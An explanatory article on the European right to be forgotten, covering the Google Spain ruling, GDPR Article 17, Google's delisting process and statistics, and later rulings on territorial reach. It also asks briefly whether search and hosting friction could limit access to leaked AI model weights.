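# Search delisting under the right to be forgotten, and whether friction can limit access to escaped AI model weights

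## What did the Google Spain ruling decide, and what does delisting leave in place?

The right to be forgotten allows people in Europe to have certain personal information about them erased, or removed from search results for their name. It dates in its present form from 13 May 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (case C-131/12), a dispute between Google and a Spaniard over two old newspaper notices. Since 2018 the right has rested on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A search engine that grants a request delists the link, which means that it removes the link from results for the person's name while the page itself stays online.

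Delisting makes information harder to find but doesn't delete it. Privacy law has a long-running debate about whether that achieves much, and the same question now applies to artificial intelligence. Companies that develop AI can lose control of the files that make their models run, and once strangers hold copies, nobody can delete them all. Hosting services and search engines could still make the files harder to get. How much that would achieve depends a good deal on what delisting was meant to do for personal information and what it has done.

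### The auction notices

On 19 January and 9 March 1998, *La Vanguardia*, a daily newspaper with a large circulation in Catalonia, published notices of a real-estate auction to recover social security debts. The notices named Mario Costeja González as the property's owner. Spain's Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered their publication to attract as many bidders as possible. The notices also appeared in the online edition, and years later a Google search for his name returned links to them.

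He first asked the newspaper to take the pages down, but it refused because the ministry had ordered their publication. The Dutch legal scholars Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) report in *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* that he then wrote to Google's Spanish office, which passed the request to Google Inc. in the United States. On 5 March 2010 he complained to the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD. He wanted *La Vanguardia* to remove or alter the pages, or at least use the available tools to shield them from search engines, and he wanted Google to stop showing them. He said the debt proceedings had been over for years and were now irrelevant.

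On 30 July 2010 the authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because the ministry's order legally justified the publication, but upheld the complaint against Google. It reasoned that a search engine operator could have a duty to withdraw data even where a statute justified keeping the same data on the original website. Google Spain and Google Inc. each sued. The Audiencia Nacional, Spain's National High Court, joined the two actions and asked the Court of Justice how to apply the EU's 1995 data protection directive to technology that had appeared after it.

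### How the Court reasoned

The Court of Justice first considered whether a search engine processes personal data. Google argued that it does not, because its software takes in everything on the web without separating personal data from the rest. The court disagreed. A search engine collects data when it crawls the web, records and organises the data in an index, stores the index on servers and makes it available in lists of results, and the directive's definition of processing includes all of those operations. It made no difference that the engine handles other information in the same way, or that somebody else had already published the data and the engine did not alter it.

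The more important question was who is responsible for the processing. Data protection law places its duties on the "controller", the person or body that determines the purposes and means of processing. Google said it had no knowledge of the personal data on other people's pages and no control over it. The Court accepted that publishers control their pages but treated running a search engine as a separate activity, whose purposes and means the operator sets. That activity has its own effects, because it brings a page to people who would otherwise never have found it. Publishers can tell search engines to skip a page with a robots.txt file or a "noindex" code, but the Court held that a publisher's failure to do so does not release the operator from its own responsibility.

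Google also argued that EU law did not reach it. Google Inc. operated the search engine from the United States, and the subsidiary in Madrid only sold advertising. But the directive covered processing carried out "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in a member state, and the Court read those words broadly. The advertising makes the search engine profitable, the search engine gives the advertising somewhere to appear, and users see both on the same page. Spanish law therefore applied to Google Inc. (Which countries' users must then stop seeing a delisted link is a separate matter, which the Court took up in later cases.)

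In the central part of the judgment, the Court considered that a link in the search results for a person's name can interfere with privacy more seriously than the page itself. A 1998 newspaper page reports an auction, but a list of results for a name brings together material on many sides of someone's life that would otherwise be very hard to connect. Any user can then build "a more or less detailed profile" of the person.

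This is also why the court rejected Google's argument that a complainant should go to the publisher first. The publisher may have a legal ground for keeping a page, such as the directive's exemption for journalism, that a search engine lacks. Because their interests differ, the balance may favour keeping the page but removing the link. The court also reasoned that people would never get complete protection if they had to secure erasure at the source before approaching a search engine, given "the ease with which information published on a website can be replicated" and the number of publishers outside EU law.

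The right to a delisting comes from the directive, which let people demand erasure of data whose processing broke its rules. The Court held that processing accurate, lawfully published data can come to break those rules with time. This happens when the data appear to be "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", given the purposes of the search engine's processing and the time that has passed. The person need not show that the link does any harm. If the test is met, the person's rights "override, as a rule", both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name. The exception is when the public has a preponderant interest in access, for instance because of "the role played by the data subject in public life".

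Applied to Costeja González, the test gave a fairly clear result. The notices were sensitive for his private life, they had first appeared sixteen years earlier, and the Court saw no special public interest in them, although it left the final decision on that point to the Spanish court. It was much less clear how to apply the test to harder cases. 5RB's *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos*, a case note from a London media law chambers, pointed out that the judges gave no detailed guidance on weighing the public's access to the complete online record.

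### Did the Court neglect freedom of expression?

In their criticism of the judgment, Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that delisting interferes with the freedom of expression of several parties. Publishers have a right to reach an audience as well as to publish, and a publication is harder to find when it no longer appears in searches for a person's name. The public has a right to receive information. A search engine operator arguably also expresses something when it selects and ranks results. Yet the judgment does not explicitly mention freedom of expression, and it refers to the "interests" of people who search rather than their rights.

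The phrase "as a rule" troubled them most. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, gives privacy and free expression equal weight and decides case by case. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe*, illustrate this method with a 2012 case. The German tabloid *Bild* had reported on its front page that a television actor was arrested at the Munich beer festival with 0.23 grams of cocaine, and German courts prohibited further publication of the article. The Strasbourg judges concluded that Germany had violated the publisher's freedom of expression, because the actor was well known, the police had arrested him in public, he had discussed his private life in interviews and the story had a sufficient factual basis. In *Google Spain*, the Luxembourg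 judges cited none of this case law on balancing and started from a presumption in favour of privacy.

Another complaint was that the ruling left the weighing to search companies. Before the judgment, the Court's Advocate General, Niilo Jääskinen, had advised against treating a search engine as the controller of data on other people's pages. He thought search companies should not have to settle such conflicts case by case, and that they might simply withdraw links whenever somebody objected. In his view, the publisher would have no adequate legal protection in a private matter between the complainant and the search company, and the result would be "the censuring of his published content by a private party".

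The best reply is that delisting is narrow. Suppose a newspaper notice about an auction at 10 Eye Street mentions John Doe. After a successful request, the notice no longer appears in searches for "John Doe", but it still appears in searches for "10 Eye Street", and anyone can still read it at its URL. For this reason, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, predicted that the effect on free expression and access to information would in practice be "very limited". By 2018, Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius had softened their own position. They noted that the Court used the words "as a rule" specifically about delisting requests and had not said that privacy generally outranks other rights. They added that the exception for people in public life resembles how the European Court of Human Rights considers how well known a person is.

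That reply is reasonable, but delisting cannot both protect the person well and leave people who search by name almost unaffected. A historian of debt auctions, or a neighbour who types in the street address, can still find the notice. A prospective client who wonders whether Costeja González pays his debts has only the name to search, and for that client the notice has nearly vanished, which was the purpose of the request. Delisting therefore has to be defended on the grounds that most people who search for a private citizen's name have no strong claim to sixteen-year-old facts about him, and that the exception for public life covers the cases where they do. That exception may be wider than it first looks. The Working Party's guidelines include business people and members of regulated professions among those who usually play a role in public life. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe Costeja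 González as a lawyer, so on that reading his case was closer than the Court suggested.

The reply does not answer the complaint about private decision-making. Even if each delisting has little effect, a company still makes the first decision, and usually nobody reviews it unless the complainant or the publisher objects.

### Article 17 of the GDPR

When the Court ruled, the EU was already replacing the directive. The European Commission had proposed a new regulation in January 2012, and early drafts called its Article 17 a "right to be forgotten". Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the name misleading in 2014, since nobody can have a right to make other people forget something, and they insisted that *Google Spain* had created only a right to be delisted. The EU adopted the regulation as the GDPR on 27 April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. The name remained in use, and the final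 heading of Article 17 is "Right to erasure", with "right to be forgotten" in brackets.

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person require a controller to erase personal data on several grounds. The controller may no longer need the data for the purposes for which it collected them, which is close to the Court's "no longer relevant". The person may have withdrawn consent, or the processing may have been unlawful from the start. The person may also object to the processing, and the controller may have no overriding legitimate reason to continue. Article 21 requires the controller to show compelling grounds for continuing, whereas the directive had required the person to show compelling grounds for objecting.

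Article 17 has no special rule for search engines, so delisting under it still depends on the holding in *Google Spain* that the operator is a controller with duties separate from the publisher's. But Article 17 adds an exception that the ruling did not include. The right to erasure does not apply where the processing is necessary for exercising the right of freedom of expression and information, and the text sets no presumption against that right. How much this has changed in practice depends on the people who review requests.

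Under the second paragraph of the article, a controller that has made personal data public and then has to erase them must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased too. Whether steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The legislators evidently expected that copies would outlive the erasure of an original, and they did not make the first publisher responsible for finding them and having them erased.

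### The page, the index and the copies

Someone who wants information to disappear from the web has to consider three things, which different people control. The first is the stored page, in this case the notice in *La Vanguardia*'s archive. Removing it is deletion, and only the publisher, or someone with power over the publisher, can do it. The second is the index, the search operator's record of which pages exist and what they contain, which it uses to produce its lists of results. The third is any copy of the page that someone else holds, such as a repost on another site, an archive's duplicate or a file on somebody's disk.

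*Google Spain* applies only to the search index. The operator can keep the notice in its index but must stop showing it in results for searches of the person's name. According to Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Google chose to go slightly further and also removes the link from results for queries that combine the name with other words. The notice itself stayed in the newspaper's online archive, at an address that their 2018 chapter cites as last visited in September 2017, more than three years after Costeja González won.

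Delisting is attractive where copies exist because publishers are many, scattered and sometimes beyond the law's reach, while a search operator is a single company with an office in Madrid. The Court in effect made this point in its remark about replication. But a copy on another site has its own address and can appear in the results as a new link. Search companies can do nothing about a copy on a private disk, because it is not in any index.

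Deletion at the source has the same problem. A California law lets minors delete what they have posted online but does not cover reposts by other people, so critics said it could not meet its goal. A commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society conceded the technical point but defended the law because it makes unwanted material harder to find. The critics were thinking of infamous posts that everybody copies, but most embarrassing posts interest almost nobody.

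Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested in 2014 that the Spanish ministry might let search engines index its auction notices for only a few years. Bidders would find the notices during the auction, and the notices would later drop out of search results without anyone having to complain. This middle course would leave both the publication and the law on erasure unchanged.

### Practical obscurity

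The idea that public information can still deserve some protection from easy discovery is older than the web. Its usual source is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) kept criminal-history summaries (rap sheets) on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group requested the one on Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They wanted only information already on the public record, and argued that Medico's privacy interest in it was close to zero. An appeals court had largely agreed with them.

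The Supreme Court reversed. The justices accepted that arrests and convictions are public events, but saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". They used the government's term, "practical obscurity", for the difficulty of finding the scattered records, and held that the freedom of information statute did not require the FBI to end that obscurity by releasing the summary. Part of their reasoning was that computers keep information people would otherwise have forgotten.

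Twenty-five years later the Court of Justice reasoned about name searches in much the same way. In both cases the compilation does a harm that the single items do not. The FBI had never released its compilation to the public, so the American court only had to let the agency withhold it, but the European court had to order part of Google's compilation removed because it was already public. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe delisting as bringing back "some practical obscurity" to a notice that would probably have faded from memory if search engines had not existed.

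The media-law scholar Jane Kirtley objected to the idea of practical obscurity, arguing that moving a record from paper into a database should not change its inherently public nature. American courts have mostly declined to extend the idea to the web, where they tend to treat anything without a password as public. In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) tried to give courts a usable definition. They proposed that information is obscure online if it lacks one or more factors essential to discovery or comprehension. They named four: whether search engines can find it, whether anyone can open it without a password or similar barrier, whether it identifies the person concerned, and whether an outsider can understand it. On the resulting scale, a blog that only invited readers can open and no search engine lists is near the obscure end, while a public Twitter account under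 a first name and a blurry photograph is closer to the obvious end.

Delisting changes one factor on that scale, for one sort of query. Hartzog and Stutzman had suggested a similar legal remedy before *Google Spain*. A person who sues a website over private facts might accept having the site block the article from search instead of deleting it or paying damages. They acknowledged that obscurity is poor protection for material many people want to share, and that nobody can predict well what will spread. It suits the large amount of information that interests almost no one but could still hurt someone if an employer found it.

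They also noted that computer security specialists distrust obscurity because they plan for an adversary who already has the hidden information, a concern that bears directly on AI. Privacy law mostly deals with people who are mildly curious. An article published by Stanford CIS (2013) addressed both cases, saying that competent and determined searchers with the right tools will always find a way, while great effort deters the less committed.

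### From obscurity to escaped model weights

Delisting is one source of friction, which is any extra time, effort, skill, money or risk needed to reach information that still exists. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, use the word for obstacles that a society deliberately puts in the way of government surveillance, such as warrant requirements and strong encryption. Their later essay, *On the Right to Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2026), defines obscurity as protection that arises when personal information is difficult "for some people" to obtain or interpret correctly. The phrase "for some people" is important because an obstacle that stops one person can merely delay another.

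Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes a trained AI model work, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Escaped weights are weights that are outside their developer's control against its wishes, through a leak, a theft or a release that the developer later withdrew. Deleting every copy is then not feasible, for the same reason that the Court of Justice gave about websites, which is that copying is easy and some of the people who hold copies are beyond the reach of the law. A partial recall is still possible. It reduces how many people reach or use released information without destroying every copy, as delisting does for a newspaper page. The question is whether friction added by search engines, and by platforms such as Hugging Face that host files for download, could achieve a useful partial recall of escaped weights.

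There are at least two reasons to doubt that similar friction would work for model weights. First, the harm from an old debt notice comes mainly from acquaintances, clients and employers who look up a name in passing, so stopping casual searchers removes most of it, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model could come from a few people who are prepared to search hard. Second, anyone who has already downloaded the weights doesn't need to find them again.

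## How does a search engine handle a delisting request, and how many succeed?

A delisting request to Google starts with an online form. The fullest account of what happens next is *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), which analyses the requests Google Search received between 30 May 2014, when Google opened the form, and 31 May 2019. In that time, 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist 3,231,694 URLs. The paper's authors all worked for Google and used records that nobody outside the company has seen, so outsiders cannot check their results.

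### From the form to the decision

People in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland can apply for delisting. The requester gives a name and email address, picks a country, and sends a document as proof of identity, which need not be a government ID. The requester also lists the URLs, the searches that lead to them, and a short explanation of how the pages relate to him or her. A lawyer or other representative can file the request instead.

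Listing the URLs is the laborious part of a request. Google considers only the URLs it receives, so a person whose story appears on six websites has to find and submit six URLs. A developer who wanted search engines to drop every mirror of its leaked model weights (a mirror is a further copy kept elsewhere in case the first disappears) would likewise have to find and submit the URL of each one. Bertram and colleagues report that 25.8% of requests since 2016 have failed because of the requester's own errors, such as entering "facebook.com" instead of the URL of a particular profile, or naming a page that Google had never indexed.

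In the procedure they describe, at least one human reviewer read every request and applied four criteria. The first was whether the request was valid, with exact URLs and a real connection to a European country. The second was the requester's identity, which the reviewer checked to catch impostors and because the public has a stronger interest in the actions of a politician than in those of a private person or a child. The third was the content. Future customers may want to know about somebody's business record, and the general public may want to know about a violent crime, but few people have a claim to know a stranger's medical history. The reviewer also considered how far the person had agreed to publication. The fourth criterion was the source, since a government page may exist because officials decided that the public should know the information.

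A 2019 paper reported that Google's delisting decisions involved no automation, and in February 2025 Google's transparency page, *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, still described a manual review. Software now sorts incoming requests and can decide the straightforward ones, according to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*. Trained reviewers, some of them employed by outside contractors, handle the others, and difficult cases go to senior staff and lawyers. The FAQ doesn't include a figure for how many requests the software decides alone.

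Reviewers need to check requests carefully because some contain false claims. One businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google court papers that appeared to show his acquittal, and reviewers delisted 150 URLs. He later asked Google to delist reports of another conviction, for forging court documents about that acquittal. The reviewers re-examined his papers, found that he had forged them, and reinstated all 150 links. Another requester had two recent convictions for domestic violence. Only the first was "spent", meaning that local law no longer held it against the requester, and Google refused the request because it attributed every page to that conviction.

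During the first two months, the median decision took 85 days, while reviewers worked out what "inadequate" or "excessive" meant in practice. From January 2017 the median was six days. Google emails the requester its decision and briefly explains any refusal. Where it can, it also notifies the owner of a delisted page, without sharing personal data about the requester. The owner may ask for a second review.

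A requester who disagrees with a refusal can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. In a 2022 Irish case, the Data Protection Commission's *Delisting request made to internet search engine*, a person asked an unnamed search engine to delist pages of allegedly defamatory comments about their business conduct. The operator refused because the comments concerned the person's professional life. While the regulator was handling the complaint, the operator delisted the pages in Ireland only, and the webmaster took all of them offline, but the complainant still wanted delisting across Europe. The regulator dismissed the complaint because the person was still in the same business, most of the disputed content was plainly the opinion of third parties, and nobody had sued the publishers for defamation.

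### What Google delists and what it refuses

Over the five years, Google delisted 44.5% of the URLs. The rate depended most on the page's content. The table gives Bertram and colleagues' figures for January 2016 to May 2019, when reviewers labelled each page by content. It excludes URLs that requesters filed incorrectly.

| Content of the page | Share of requested URLs | Delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's name not found in the content | 20.0% | 100% |
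| Personal information (home address, contact details, images) | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Sensitive information (health, sexual orientation, creed, ethnicity, political affiliation) | 2.5% | 92.6% |
| Crime | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| Material the requester wrote | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| Professional information | 23.9% | 20.7% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Politics | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Other | 16.3% | 70.4% |

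The first row accounts for roughly a third of everything Google delisted in the period. These pages appeared in searches for a name that their text did not contain, so the public lost almost nothing when Google delisted them. Requests about home addresses and medical details are nearly as easy to decide. The hard cases are mostly reports of crime and professional misconduct, which made up about 17% of the requested URLs but only about a tenth of those delisted. Only a minority of requests try to hide a criminal past, but the public has the most to lose from granting them.

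The paper's examples give some idea of how reviewers decide which links to delist. Google refused to delist an article about the long prison sentence that a senior figure at a major company received for attempted fraud. It delisted a report of an acquittal for domestic violence in a case where the judge had seen no medical evidence of the alleged injuries. A former politician asked Google to delist a Wikipedia page about a conviction that the politician said was spent, and Google refused because of the requester's public role. It granted a request from a minor who had given an interview after surviving a terrorist attack, even though the minor had chosen to speak.

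Google delisted URLs less often for people in public life, as one would expect from the Court's exception for them. It delisted 77.2% of the URLs submitted by minors, 46.5% of those from private individuals, 37.7% of those from public figures outside government and 13.2% of those from politicians and officials. It delisted none for companies, because only people have the right.

Success rates ranged from 25% to 53% by country, partly because of differences in what newspapers publish, so they don't show how lenient reviewers were toward each nationality. Italian and British newspapers tend to name people in crime reports, while French and German ones tend to leave names out. News pages therefore made up 33.0% of requested URLs from Italy and 26.2% from the United Kingdom, but only 12.1% from France and 10.5% from Germany. Google delisted 34.5% of the news pages, compared with 52.8% of pages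 in online directories. In Spain, 10.4% of requested URLs were government pages, many of them official notices like the one that led to the *Google Spain* case. One requester asked Google to delist three links to a notice summoning them to city hall over a tax debt, and Google delisted all three.

A small group of requesters makes heavy use of the procedure. Three quarters of requesters asked about five URLs or fewer, but the 1,000 most active, 0.2% of the total, submitted 16.3% of all URLs. Most were law firms and reputation-management agencies, along with some people who had a large online presence. These 1,000 obtained 23.4% of the delistings, a success rate of about 64%, compared with about 41% for everybody else. Professionals may write better requests or know which ones not to submit. Either way, people who can pay for help probably do better, even though filing a request is free.

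A page can disappear from search results even after Google refuses to delist it. For one popular Italian news site, about 20% of the URLs in delisting requests were also on the site's own list of pages that search engines should skip. These included articles that Google had refused to delist because of the public interest. It is unclear why the publisher listed them, but they disappeared from results for every query, while delisting would have removed them only from searches for the person's name.

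Sometimes the source site goes offline. Requests about directory sites fell steeply after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and 80% of the directories that had attracted requests before then attracted none afterwards. When the researchers tested the most-requested of these sites, only 54.6% were still online. They think the regulation was the likely cause.

### The totals since 2019

By 16 February 2025 Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 URLs, and had delisted 3,028,798 of them, or 51.3% of those it had decided on. Microsoft publishes separate counts for Bing, so Europeans have made more requests than this. The rise from Bertram and colleagues' 44.5% may not mean that Google has become more willing to delist, because the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. The 51.3% leaves out about 900,000 URLs that were still awaiting review or on which Google wanted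 more information. With those included, the delisted share is also 44.5%. Bertram and colleagues left out pending URLs too, but they counted faulty requests as refusals, and it is unclear how many of those the newer figure excludes.

The weekly series that Google now publishes shows a total of about 3.13 million URLs at the beginning of June 2019, almost 100,000 fewer than the paper counted. Much of the difference comes from a correction in December 2019, when Google found an error in its calculations and subtracted 65,063 URLs from the total, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*. Google had also stopped counting spam in 2017.

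Use of the right is growing again after a long flat period. Google received requests to delist about 282,000 URLs in the first two months, and then an average of 47,000 a month from January 2015 until the study ended. *Overshared online?* (2025), an analysis by Surfshark, which sells privacy software, reported close to 180,000 requests covering more than 800,000 URLs in 2024. Google's weekly running totals are consistent with this. Between the last Sunday of 2023 and the last Sunday of 2024, they rose by 177,028 requests and 813,947 URLs, or about 68,000 URLs a month. That was 10% more requests and 37% more URLs than in 2023.

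Much of the growth came from Sweden, whose residents submitted nearly 200,000 URLs in 2024, more than those of any other country. About 130,000 of these were directory pages. Google has now delisted more pages from the Swedish site mrkoll.se than from any other site, with 57,541, ahead of Facebook's main address with 50,201. Mrkoll was not among the twenty most-requested sites in the 2019 paper. The directory requests also help to explain why Surfshark found a success rate above 60% for 2024. Google delisted 99% of the pages it classed as personal information that year, so a large increase in requests about home addresses will raise the average even if reviewers judge news articles as before.

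These figures count requests and decisions, not readership. The totals would be the same whether a page that Google delisted in 2016 lost most of its visitors or already had none.

### A private company as judge

Google has refused to delist a large share of the URLs submitted to it, even leaving aside requests that failed because of requesters' errors. Advocate General Jääskinen's fear that search companies would withdraw links on demand has not come true at Google.

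People can object to a private company deciding these requests whether they think it refuses too many or too few. VareseNews (2014) quoted an Italian lawyer, Scorza, who complained within months of the ruling that a corporation and its rules had become the judge of collective memory, deciding what was news and what was history. By his figures, Google was then refusing 72% of requests from Italy.

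The main advantage of having Google decide requests is that it can handle the volume. Google received requests to delist more than 2,200 URLs a day in 2024, and after 2017 it decided the typical one in under a week. Costeja González waited more than four years for the Court of Justice to rule. Courts could not examine 800,000 URLs a year that closely, and hardly anyone would go to court over an unwanted address listing. A public agency could in principle do the work, but it would need a staff of reviewers much like the one Google already pays.

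Outsiders can see little of this process, which is harder to defend. In 2015, 80 academics published an open letter asking Google for more data. From January 2016, Google's reviewers labelled each request by type of site, content and requester, and the statistics in the 2019 paper come from those labels. But Bertram and colleagues would not disclose the URLs or the justification for particular verdicts, because doing so could identify the people who had asked for privacy. Outsiders therefore have only percentages and a few dozen anonymised summaries that Google chose. Google can't publish its files, since a public register of delisted pages would undo the delistings, but it could show a random sample to a regulator, or to researchers under a duty of confidence. Outsiders would then know whether similar cases get similar answers.

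The means of challenge are also unequal. A requester who thinks Google was wrong to refuse can take the case to a public authority. If Google wrongly delists a page, the website's owner can ask it to reconsider, but people who would have searched for the page never learn that it was delisted. The notices Google sends to website owners are therefore important for catching mistakes. When European regulators questioned the legal basis for these notices, Google replied in a letter, reported by Entrepreneur, that information from webmasters had led it to reverse some removals. The notices have thus helped expose at least some wrong delistings, though some news outlets have also used them to publish lists of the affected articles.

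### The Milan order

In October 2026 the Tribunale di Milano, Milan's court of first instance, ruled against Google's American, Irish and Italian companies in a collective action brought by members of Algopolio, a digital rights association. According to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, which cites the news agency ANSA, the court held that Google relied too much on standardised, automated replies to requesters and so fell short of Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR.

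The court gave Google until 15 November 2026 to change the procedure. According to D'Enrico (2026), in *Diritto all'oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*, Google must let requesters attach supporting documents and must justify each refusal with comprehensible reasons specific to the case. Google faces a penalty of €20,000 for each day of delay, which is trivial for a company of its size unless the delay is very long.

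The documents would matter most in crime cases, where about half of requests succeed and the outcome often depends on whether a court acquitted the person or whether a conviction is spent. Reviewers would also have more forgeries to catch. Requesters could answer a specific reason, such as that an article still matters because they work in the same trade, but they can hardly argue with a stock paragraph about public interest.

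It is less clear how much automation the order allows. Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) reports that Barbara Randazzo, one of the claimants' lawyers, told reporters that the court requires individualised procedures that are not automated. On her reading, Google might have to stop using software to decide simple requests, at least for Italians. The two requirements that D'Enrico lists would still let software grant easy requests, because nobody needs to give reasons for granting a request. Google responded that it disagreed and would appeal, and that its dedicated teams meticulously examine each case.

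The deadline has passed, and there is no public report that Google has changed its form, won a suspension or begun to pay the penalty. No appeal ruling has appeared either. On 30 November, Coraggio (2026), in *Puoi davvero cancellare il tuo passato da Internet?*, was still describing to Italian listeners what the order would change. Even if the order survives appeal, it covers only what Google tells the person who made the request, so publishers and the public would see no more of Google's reasoning than they do now.

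### What people think of delisting

Google researchers have also surveyed the public. In a vignette experiment, Lloyd and Umbach (2025), *Right to Be Delisted?*, gave a representative sample of more than 20,000 people in five countries short descriptions of delisting cases, varying the details. They deliberately chose difficult cases, in which the page had some public interest. Respondents generally felt warmer towards a search engine that left the information accessible than towards one that delisted it, though how much warmer depended on the details of the case. People in countries where the right to be forgotten is in force knew more about it and were more willing to support both the right and particular delistings. According to the abstract on Google's research site, *Right to be Delisted* (2025), the legislation probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

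The experiment is large, but it is easy to read too much into its main result. It measured warmth towards a search engine, which particularly interests a company that runs one. A respondent can like a search engine for keeping a page and still accept that the person named on it has a right to have it delisted. The 20,000 respondents were also not asked about a stranger's home address in a directory, which is closer to what Swedes were submitting by the tens of thousands in 2024. Lloyd and Umbach conclude that experts who know the local context should review delisting requests. That is sound advice for a newspaper report of an old conviction, but a directory listing probably doesn't need that much scrutiny.

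## How far does a delisting reach?

After a successful request, a searcher may find the information immediately or not at all, depending mostly on what they type and where they are.

### The words in the query

A delisted link still appears in searches that leave out the person's name, because the Court of Justice (CJEU) was concerned with the profile that a name search produces. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) point out in *Freedom of expression and 'right to be forgotten' cases in the Netherlands* that name search results can also be hard to judge, since search engines often show excerpts without their original context. In *GC and Others* (case C-136/17), a 2019 judgment on sensitive data, the CJEU confirmed that a search operator is responsible because it shows the link to people who search for a name, not because personal data appear on someone else's page.

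A patient who searches for her doctor's name will not find a delisted report of a fatal accident he caused. But someone who remembers the accident can still find the report, which names him, by searching for the place and year. Delisting therefore does little to protect someone whose neighbours already know part of the story.

### From country domains to locations

Google at first removed delisted links from its European sites, such as google.fr and google.de, but not from google.com. A user in France who typed google.com was normally redirected to google.fr, but could switch back to google.com and find the link there.

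On 21 May 2015 the president of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave Google formal notice to apply delistings to all its domains. Google refused. Its global privacy counsel, Fleischer (2015), wrote that the company disagreed in principle with the regulator's claim to global authority and had asked the CNIL to withdraw the notice.

Google offered a compromise the following March. According to Google's *Adapting our approach to the European right to be forgotten* (2016), it would also use signals such as IP addresses, which show roughly where an internet connection is, to hide a delisted link on all its search domains from anyone searching in the requester's country. It applied the change to earlier delistings too. The CNIL thought this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 on 10 March 2016.

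Google asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the penalty, and the Conseil d'État referred the question of territory to the Court of Justice. While the case was pending, Google changed its search engine again, choosing which national version to show by the user's presumed location instead of the domain the user typed.

### Google v CNIL

On 24 September 2019, in *Google v CNIL* (case C-507/17), the CJEU ruled that EU law does not require a search engine to delist a link on all its versions worldwide. But the search engine must delist it on the versions for all EU member states, not only the one for the requester's country.

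The judges accepted much of the CNIL's argument. They said that worldwide delisting would fully meet the law's aim of a high level of protection, and that a link visible outside the Union may have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person inside it. The EU legislature could therefore impose a worldwide duty, but the judges found no sign in the directive or the GDPR that the legislature had meant to. Many other countries do not recognise the right, and the balance between privacy and access to information varies greatly around the world. The GDPR also gives European regulators a procedure for agreeing on a delisting within the Union, but none for the rest of the world.

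The Court also required operators to take measures that prevent users in the member states from reaching the link through a name search or, "at the very least, seriously discourage" them. It took this wording by analogy from earlier cases on internet providers and copyright infringement. This is a legal standard of friction, since an operator can meet it even if a few persistent people get through.

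Suppose Google has granted a request from a woman in Lyon to delist an old article, and other people then search for her name. The table shows what they would see under Google's stated practice in each period and under the Court's ruling.

| Searcher | Before March 2016 | From March 2016 | Under the 2019 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Paris, on google.fr | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| In Paris, on google.com | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
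| In Berlin, on google.com | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| In New York, on google.com | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| In Paris, on google.com, through a connection in New York | Shown | Shown | Shown |

The person in the last row uses a virtual private network (VPN), a service that passes internet traffic through a server elsewhere. Google receives the New York server's address and, unless it has some other sign of the user's location, shows the American results. The user is still searching from a member state, so the duty to discourage applies. The Court left the Conseil d'État to decide whether location-based hiding discourages people seriously enough. It probably does for people who are merely curious. A landlord checking a prospective tenant, for example, would think to search from another country only if he suspected that something was missing.

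The ruling also left room for national authorities to go further. EPIC's *The Right to Be Forgotten (Google v. Spain)*, a page from an American privacy group that supported the CNIL, highlights paragraph 72, where the Court observed that EU law does not prohibit worldwide delisting either. A national regulator or court may weigh privacy against freedom of information by its own country's standards and, where appropriate, order a search engine to delist a link on all its versions. The CNIL read the passage the same way, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. The regulator could therefore no longer require worldwide delisting as a general rule, but it could still order it in a particular case. The Conseil d'État annulled the €100,000 penalty in March 2020.

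Google had argued that a worldwide order would breach the courtesy that states owe one another and disproportionately restrict freedom of expression. That is a strong objection to a general rule, because a French regulator would decide what Americans can find about people in France, and other governments could demand the same power over what the French can find. The territorial limit also does fairly little harm to most requesters, since the people whose opinion matters to them mostly live nearby, though it does a good deal more to someone from Lyon who is applying for a job in New York.

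### Sensitive data and old convictions

The Court decided *GC and Others* on the same day. The case began when the CNIL rejected four people's complaints against Google. One was a politician who wanted to delist a satirical photomontage of her. The other links led to articles about a former public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, a judicial investigation of another politician, and a man's sentence for sexual assaults on minors.

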